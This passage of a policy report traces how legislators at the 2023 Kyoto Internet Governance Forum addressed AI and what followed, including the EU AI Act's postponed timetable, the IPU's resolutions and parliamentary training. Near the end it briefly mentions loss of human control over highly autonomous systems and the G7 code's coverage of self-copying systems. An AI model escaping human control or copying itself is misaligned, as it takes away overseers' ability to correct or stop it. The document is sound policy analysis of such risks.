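The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend it through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member governments, on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The timetable is now as follows:

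| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, without fines for their providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including labels for AI-made content; the Commission can enforce the duties for models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on nudification apps; marking rules for content generators already on the market before August |
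| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and exams |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because technical standards were late. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the act, so companies wanted to see them before the rules applied. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second one that August. According to the European Parliament guide, the first standard came out only in October 2026. It covers quality management, and the others are still in development.

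The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the amendment as a way to help companies while keeping the act's main provisions. The law firm ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) says it also eases the burden on smaller firms and strengthens the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU made mostly cosmetic changes and gave itself more time. But the delay matters a great deal to someone whose job application is badly handled by a sorting program today, because the high-risk rules will not apply for another year.

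The EU can already enforce its rules on models, but most of its rules on high-risk uses don't apply yet. The Commission hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models and points their developers to a code of practice instead. It also has far fewer developers to supervise than there are companies with high-risk systems. These differences may partly explain the gap, so it doesn't necessarily show that technology is easier to regulate than uses. Benifei's advice in Kyoto to plan for enforcement has held up better than his advice about uses.

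### Data quality and frightened legislators

At the data session on 8 October, Tobias Bacherle, a Green member of the German parliament, argued that decisions based on AI are only as good as the data behind them. Good data depends on people's willingness to share it, which requires trust in the government or company that asks. By his estimate, almost half of internet users believed they had no control over their data. He suggested data trustees, intermediaries who would check that a company or researcher used someone's data only for the purpose that person had agreed to.

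A data trustee could work well for medical research, which was Bacherle's own example. It has little to do with how companies built generative AI, because they took much of their training text from the web without asking the people who wrote it, and a trustee can't control data that a company never requested. Bacherle said that OpenAI had used data it was not allowed to use and had relied on click workers in "horrible conditions", though he gave no evidence in the session. He also wanted more transparency about training data, and the summaries that the AI Act now requires partly meet this demand.

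He said the one "bright light" in generative AI was that it frightened legislators. Fear often leads them to dumb conclusions, he said, but it also makes them interested. He had seen such conclusions in Germany, where people alarmed by conspiracy theories on the messaging service Telegram had asked whether the state could just shut it down.

A member from Nepal, who had heard people talk about generative AI, asked whether there was a secretariat where legislators could send staff to find out what was happening. Bacherle recommended meetings like the one in Kyoto, and Tresca suggested expert groups and public hearings. Neither would help a small parliament much between meetings. At the roundtable, Al-Abdulkarim suggested that the IPU could give developing countries access to material on AI standards and policies.

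Alison Gillwald, director of Research ICT Africa, thought parliaments also needed to reorganise their committees. Many leave AI to science and technology committees, she said, while other members deal with communications, so the members who discuss AI may never consider whether people have internet access. She said that fewer than half of people in most African countries were online, and that the rest were invisible to the algorithms. She wanted committees that bring together economics, security, and science and technology.

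This was one of the most practical suggestions of the track, because a parliament can change its committees without a new law or permission from anyone abroad. Al-Abdulkarim made a similar proposal the next day, suggesting that a group drawn from several committees decide which technologies to regulate first and why.

### The US Congress and the CLOUD Act

Sam George, a member of parliament from Ghana, told the roundtable that he had not seen a single member of the US Congress at the forum since the parliamentary programme began in 2019. Yet Africans depend on American platforms, and Congress makes the laws for those platforms without considering African users.

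His example was the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities with a warrant or similar order obtain data from American providers, even data stored abroad. George had said at the data session that the act let the US government access African and Asian data in ways it could not access its own citizens' data. This was an overstatement, since American authorities can obtain Americans' data with the same kinds of order. His main point is still correct, because Ghanaians can't vote for or against the people who wrote the act, yet US authorities can use it to obtain their emails and what they type into an American company's chatbot.

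George got few substantive answers at the roundtable. Schneider said he didn't think the panel could answer, and suggested that George ask the organisers to try harder to bring in members of Congress. Shrestha sympathised, saying that Nepal also lacked the EU's bargaining power and that small countries should campaign together for minimum standards. Neither Benifei nor Al-Abdulkarim responded to George.

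Bacherle had given a fuller answer the day before. He said Europeans also had trouble with the CLOUD Act because they believed it conflicted with the GDPR. But the EU could tell companies to comply with its rules or stop storing Europeans' personal data, and even the possibility of such a drastic step helped it negotiate. Ghana could make the same threat, but a large company would lose much less by leaving Ghana than by leaving Europe.

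George had drawn this conclusion himself. He asked the African Union and the Pan-African Parliament to take joint positions and bring the large companies into talks, as the EU does. The African Union already had a common framework for data policy, but according to Gillwald, very few members of parliament knew about it about six months after its adoption.

### Disinformation made with AI

The legislators' last session, on disinformation, followed the roundtable. *Counteracting disinformation to make the digital space trustworthy again* (Internet Governance Forum, 2023), the organisers' description of the session, warns that AI was making the threat worse. The main public account of the session is by one of its speakers, Irena Joveva (2023), a member of the European Parliament and former journalist. It covers little beyond her own contribution and does not mention AI. She told the session that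 even the strictest law would not eliminate disinformation, and that only readers who could tell it from the truth would do so. She therefore wanted schools to take media literacy more seriously.

Media literacy is less useful against a good AI-generated video than against a false article, because such videos no longer have flaws that viewers could learn to spot. People can still learn to check who published something. At the roundtable, Shrestha suggested that companies and universities in rich countries share their programs for detecting deepfakes with poorer countries. She also proposed a pop-up message telling people not to believe everything they see online. The first idea is better, because a general warning doesn't help people decide what to believe.

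At the high-level session where Kishida spoke, participants said that people needed to know which content came from AI, particularly before elections, Digital Watch reported. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required AI-generated or altered images, video and audio to carry clear labels and marks that software can read, and more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to Xinhua. The labels will help with content from companies and people who follow the law, but propagandists can use tools that don't add them.

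Bacherle had proposed a different approach at the data session, though he was speaking of disinformation in general. He advised legislators to judge how a message spreads rather than its content, because platforms often know which accounts are fake. A platform could then act against a network of fake accounts without working out whether a person or a machine had made the video. This would not stop a fake that real people pass on because they believe it, and Bacherle thought most misinformation spreads by accident. For those cases, he wanted platforms to show the missing context underneath the post.

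## What the output document asked for on AI, and what followed

The IGF's *Output document from the Parliamentary Track* (2023) gives the legislators' joint conclusions from Kyoto in nine points over two pages. It is dated 12 October, the last day of the forum. It begins "We, parliamentarians", but includes no list of signatories or record of a vote.

The way the organisers drafted the text probably explains this. At the next two forums, Andy Richardson of the IPU and Celine Bal of the IGF secretariat took notes during the discussions, sent round a draft and collected comments, according to Digital Watch's *[Parliamentary Session Closing] Closing remarks* (2024) and Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Closing Closing Remarks and Key Messages From the Parliamentary Track* (2025). In 2025 somebody proposed deleting the references to civil society. Richardson told the room that most speakers seemed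 to disagree and that he would set the proposal aside unless anyone wanted to argue for it. If staff wrote the Kyoto text the same way, it is an informed summary of what the legislators seemed to agree on, but it does not show how many of them supported a particular clause.

### The clauses on AI

Only point 5 is about AI, but two earlier points are relevant to it. In point 1, the legislators call for "a strong legislative and regulatory framework" for the digital space. In 1d, they add that this framework should focus on outcomes "rather than on specific technologies", which is nearly the same advice Cerf gave at the roundtable.

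In point 3, the parliamentarians say that digital laws only work if they are interoperable, meaning that different countries' rules fit together. They therefore welcome the EU's work on its AI Act and the African Union's data policy framework. The AI Act was not yet final when they welcomed it. The EU went on to regulate general-purpose models by their capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with point 1d.

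Point 5 calls for agile governance of AI and other emerging technologies. Its aims are transparency, reliability, safety and human control in how people design and use AI, with "transparency, fairness and accountability at the core". Transparency appears twice, which suggests that someone joined two lists. Point 5 probably draws on the UN Secretary-General's policy brief on the Global Digital Compact, because the legislators take note of the brief in their preamble and describe one of its objectives as agile governance of AI and other emerging technologies. The track's concept note, written before the sessions in Kyoto, had also mentioned safety, fairness, accountability and transparency.

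The output document did not define any of these aims. Human control, for example, could mean that a doctor must approve every diagnosis an AI system makes, or only that somebody can switch the system off, and each meaning would require a very different law.

The four parts of point 5 are more specific. In 5a the legislators warn that AI will widen digital divides because some regions and cultures have too little data available. Their remedy is "greater democratization and localization", based on good local data and rules to govern it. "Localization" is ambiguous here. It can mean adapting AI to local conditions, which is what the Ghanaian member wanted for his country's farmers, but in data policy it often means requiring companies to keep data inside the country. The first meaning is more likely, because the second would clash with point 4, where the legislators call for regional data frameworks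 because the internet has no national borders. The legislators don't specify who would collect the local data or who would pay for it.

In 5b they support sandboxes "to develop and test legislation relating to AI". Read literally, this means parliaments would test the law itself, whereas sandboxes are usually for testing products. Parliaments might apply a rule to a few companies or one city for a year and study the results before extending it. Or the drafters may have shortened Al-Abdulkarim's proposal, in which regulators test products and legislators use the lessons to improve a bill. Her version is easier to defend, because a parliament that tests a protective law on only part of the population has to explain to everyone else why they must wait.

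Under 5c, legislators need continual training on AI, its uses and its effects on society. In 5d, they ask the IPU to support a global dialogue among parliaments on AI governance and regulation. This is the only request in point 5 addressed to a named organisation.

The table below lists these clauses alongside remarks from the sessions. The drafters could also use UN papers and the results of the regional meetings, so a resemblance does not prove that a remark led to a clause.

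| Clause | Similar remarks in the sessions |
|---|---|
| 1d: outcomes over specific technologies | Cerf and Benifei at the roundtable; Morini Bianzino in the AI session |
| 3a: welcome for the EU AI Act | The Italian speaker defended Europe for legislating early |
| 5: agile governance | Schneider on beta versions of laws; Shrestha on temporary laws; Benifei on soft law |
| 5: transparency and safety | Bacherle on training data; Hairston on testing models |
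| 5: reliability, fairness and accountability | Only partial matches, such as Cerf on engineers' duty to explain how systems fail |
| 5: human control | No close match; Opendi worried about machines taking over people's roles |
| 5a: local data | The Ghanaian member on farming tools; Gillwald on people who are offline |
| 5b: sandboxes for legislation | Al-Abdulkarim and Tresca, who both described sandboxes for products |
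| 5c: training for legislators | The member from Nepal who asked where to send staff |
| 5d: dialogue led by the IPU | No close match; Al-Abdulkarim suggested that the IPU share material on AI |

### What the legislators left out

The output document does not mention generative AI. Yet Japan's communications minister, Junji Suzuki, wrote in the IGF summary that it had been "a major topic at this meeting", and OpenAI had sent a speaker to the legislators' own session. Everything in point 5 applies to generative AI, and a general text may stay relevant longer. But the drafters avoided the questions that were new in 2023, such as Laltaika's question of whether a developer may train a model on novels without the authors' permission.

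They do not mention the Hiroshima process either, although Ukishima had encouraged them to contribute to it. They also set no deadlines for their requests.

The G7 code and the Kyoto text almost complement each other. The G7 told developers in some detail what to test, report and secure, but made all of it voluntary. The legislators in Kyoto wanted strong law, but they listed no duties for companies that develop AI and proposed testing only legislation. They could have asked parliaments to consider making the G7's draft principles binding, which would have been a clear request that a parliament could accept or reject.

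The Kyoto IGF Messages, which cover the whole forum, include AI and emerging technologies among their eight themes. In his foreword to the IGF summary, Li highlighted three of the forum's calls to the world: closing the digital divide, respecting openness and interoperability, and creating "frameworks for the engagement of the judiciary". The legislators' text includes the first two but mentions judges only once, in a clause on disinformation. Laltaika had warned the forum that a law stays more or less theoretical until a judge interprets it, and had asked for a programme for judges like the one for legislators. His point applies to AI at least as much as to disinformation, so it is a pity that point 5 does not cover it.

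### The IPU's work on AI before and after Kyoto

The IPU had already started the dialogue that the legislators asked it to support. In September 2023, it held a summit in Montevideo with Uruguay's parliament, where delegates discussed AI. According to The Federal's *AI in parliaments* (2023), the summit built on a meeting in Helsinki the year before about considering the future in present decisions, and the head of India's delegation spoke about parliaments' role in framing AI laws.

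Later in October, delegates at the IPU's assembly in Angola began debating the need for more dialogue about AI and its effects on democracy and human rights, according to the Danish parliament's *Dansk Interparlamentarisk Gruppes bestyrelse 2024-25*. A workshop followed at the next assembly, on 25 March 2024. The IPU recorded participants' view that a handful of corporations in the Global North should not dictate government policy on AI. The Kyoto document contains nothing this pointed, although George had complained in Kyoto about Africa's dependence on American platforms.

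In October 2024 the IPU's assembly in Geneva unanimously adopted a resolution on AI, democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Its main ideas, according to the IPU's *Follow-up on implementation of the 2024 resolution* (2025), are parliamentary oversight, transparency and accountability in how developers build AI, and regulation that balances innovation with safeguards. The resolution isn't much more precise than point 5, and neither text binds parliaments. But the resolution carries more weight because national parliaments sent delegations to adopt it, while the legislators in Kyoto spoke for themselves. The IPU had 179 member parliaments in 2023, as The Federal reported, several times the number of countries represented on the Kyoto track.

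The IPU's *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments*, of December 2024, covers how parliaments should use AI in their own work. It recommends adopting AI gradually and lists research, administration and contact with the public among the uses. This could help with the slowness that Schneider described, as Al-Abdulkarim had suggested, but it would not help parliaments decide how to regulate AI.

The most concrete text came from a conference in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025, where delegates adopted 13 recommendations. An IPU committee described these as a way to carry out the 2024 resolution. According to the IPU (2025), delegates recommended that parliaments assess how ready they are for AI, set rules against AI-generated simulations in political life, look for gaps in existing laws on data protection and cybersecurity, and investigate bias. The review of existing laws is close to the first of Laltaika's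 two routes, and a parliamentary committee could begin one within a week.

The IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that more than 60 parliaments had taken "significant action" on AI by early 2026. That figure covers inquiries, new committees and public consultations as well as legislation. The IPU's announcement of a 2026 webinar, *Parliamentary oversight of AI*, said that most parliaments were still working out how to organise their work on the subject. At meetings in Geneva that July, speakers said that Jordan had built its framework from several legal instruments, Romania had proposed a parliamentary committee on AI, and the UK relied on its existing committees and expert bodies (IPU, 2026).

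### From fake images to extreme risks

In 2026 the IPU also took up dangers that the legislators in Kyoto had hardly discussed. Its main AI page, *Artificial intelligence*, now lists "potential extinction‑level events" among the risks, and the IPU has published an issue brief on what parliaments can do about extreme risks.

It also organised a webinar, the IPU's *Extreme risks from AI*, with the IGF, UNDP, UNESCO and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association. The webinar most likely took place in October 2026, because its reading list includes an IPU op-ed dated 29 September and the organisers gave the starting time in European summer time, which ended on 25 October.

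The organisers named four areas of concern:

- offensive cyber capabilities, including risks to the command and control of nuclear weapons
- help for non-experts who want to build biological or chemical weapons
- manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy
- loss of human control over highly autonomous systems

The IPU was catching up with the G7, whose October 2023 code of conduct already covered weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying systems. The organisers argued that elected representatives should help decide how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on what a society is willing to accept and experts cannot settle it by themselves. This is a better argument for involving parliaments than anything in the Kyoto text. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen, but has no special authority to decide whether the public should run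 that risk.

The webinar also discussed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its supporters want governments to agree on binding bans on building AI systems to do certain things, as well as on using them in certain ways. A ban on building a system applies before any harm has occurred, so a legislator who supports one has to give up a strict reading of clause 1d. Most legislators would probably accept this for a system that could design a pathogen.

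The announced speakers included Benifei and Lori Trahan, a member of the US House of Representatives who has co-sponsored a bill on oversight of advanced AI. George had complained in Kyoto that he never saw a member of Congress at the forum. An online panel only partly addresses that complaint, but Congress, unlike the other legislators on the panel, can pass laws for the American companies that build many of the most capable models.

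### Training for legislators

Clause 5c does not specify who should provide the training, and several organisations have since offered some. UNDP, the UN's development agency, has run AI training in Armenia and Uruguay and assessed digital readiness in Thailand, according to its *Parliaments at the heart of governing responsible AI*. AGORA, an online platform for people who work with parliaments, has advertised a webinar on AI literacy for members and their staff.

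Legislators at the 2024 forum had trouble keeping track of such offers. According to Digital Watch's record of the closing session, several asked the IGF and the IPU to collect the material in one place, and a Cuban member proposed matching each parliament's needs with what others could teach. The legislators included a version of this in their 2025 document, asking the IPU, the IGF and others to "map and share existing capacity-building resources".

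On 7 October 2026, almost three years after the Kyoto sessions, UNDP published a guidance note, *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, which covers parliaments' main concerns about AI, the support they need and how they are "beginning to take action". That wording is consistent with the IPU committee's finding in April 2026 that many parliaments face significant capacity challenges. Training clearly exists now, but a list of courses doesn't show whether the members who attended them wrote better laws, which was the aim of 5c.

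### Sandboxes in the EU AI Act

The EU has gone furthest in making sandboxes a legal duty. Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. The version adopted in 2024 set a deadline of 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed parts of the act's timetable.

These are ordinary sandboxes, for AI systems that companies have not yet put on sale. Regulators are also supposed to learn from the tests how well the rules work, which comes closest to what clause 5b describes. But the law is already in force when the testing starts, so legislators who want to use the results must amend it. The EU's Digital Omnibus shows that even an amendment meant mainly to gain time can take more than half a year.

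### The output documents of 2024 and 2025

The legislators who met in Riyadh in December 2024 opened the IGF's *Output document from the Parliamentary Track* (2024) by welcoming the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states had adopted that September. Richardson told them at the close that two themes had stood out, AI and training for parliaments. He described their recommendations as mostly about process: parliaments should take part in global talks on AI, coordinate laws within their regions and listen to a wider range of people. He called AI "an open question to parliaments" and recalled that a member from Bahrain had asked when they should act. Laltaika had told legislators in Kyoto fourteen months earlier to act at once.

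The IGF's *Output document from the Parliamentary Track* (2025), from the forum in Norway, is twice as long as the Kyoto text and much more specific. In it, legislators name deepfakes, algorithmic bias and the energy that AI systems use. They support watermarks and other ways to show where content came from, and ask platforms to give researchers preferential access to "data and processes from generative AI systems". The Kyoto text included no duty of this kind for companies. If governments enforced such access, outsiders could check what developers report about themselves.

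The legislators have since dropped the Kyoto requests for sandboxes and for human control in the design of AI. The closest match to the clause on local data is a call for more research into election threats in languages other than English. They kept agile governance, but now only encourage parliaments to explore it. They also added that each parliament regulates the digital space according to its own legal, cultural and societal frameworks, a point that the Parliamentary Assembly of the Mediterranean had pressed at the closing session. This is in tension with their call for harmonised laws.

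By then some participants wanted more than documents. At the closing session a representative of EY asked, "How do we make this more than talk?" Digital Watch reported that an Egyptian participant at his third forum wanted a table showing what parliaments had achieved each year, and that another speaker called for treaties. The final text includes a request for regular progress reports on how parliaments carry out the IPU's 2024 resolution, but it does not provide for such reports on the forum's own earlier requests.

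### How much of this came from Kyoto

Very little of the later work can be traced to the Kyoto document. The IPU had taken up AI before the legislators asked it to. In its April 2026 motion, the IPU committee cited the 2024 resolution, the Kuala Lumpur declaration and a joint statement on children's rights, but not Kyoto. The IPU presents its webinars as a follow-up to Kuala Lumpur and two 2024 resolutions. The sandbox duty goes back even further, since the Commission had included sandboxes in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

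Influence on the Global Digital Compact is harder to trace. Li had hoped that the Kyoto documents would feed into it, but the legislators had probably taken their AI aims from the Secretary-General's brief for the compact, so similar wording in the two texts would not show who influenced whom.

The Kyoto meeting may still have had an effect through its participants. The assembly in Angola met later the same month, and a legislator could easily have attended both debates. Al-Abdulkarim helped to organise the 2024 track in Riyadh. IPU staff co-wrote the 2024 and 2025 documents, and if they also worked on the Kyoto text, the request in 5d partly described the IPU's own plans. The IPU could then use the clause as evidence of demand, but it would be wrong to count the later resolutions as results of it.

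The IPU's influence on the forum is much easier to document, because the legislators in Norway cited the IPU's resolution and guidelines by name.

The next forum will meet in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026 under the theme "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence", according to APC (2026), a network of civil society groups. It will be the first since the General Assembly made the IGF permanent.
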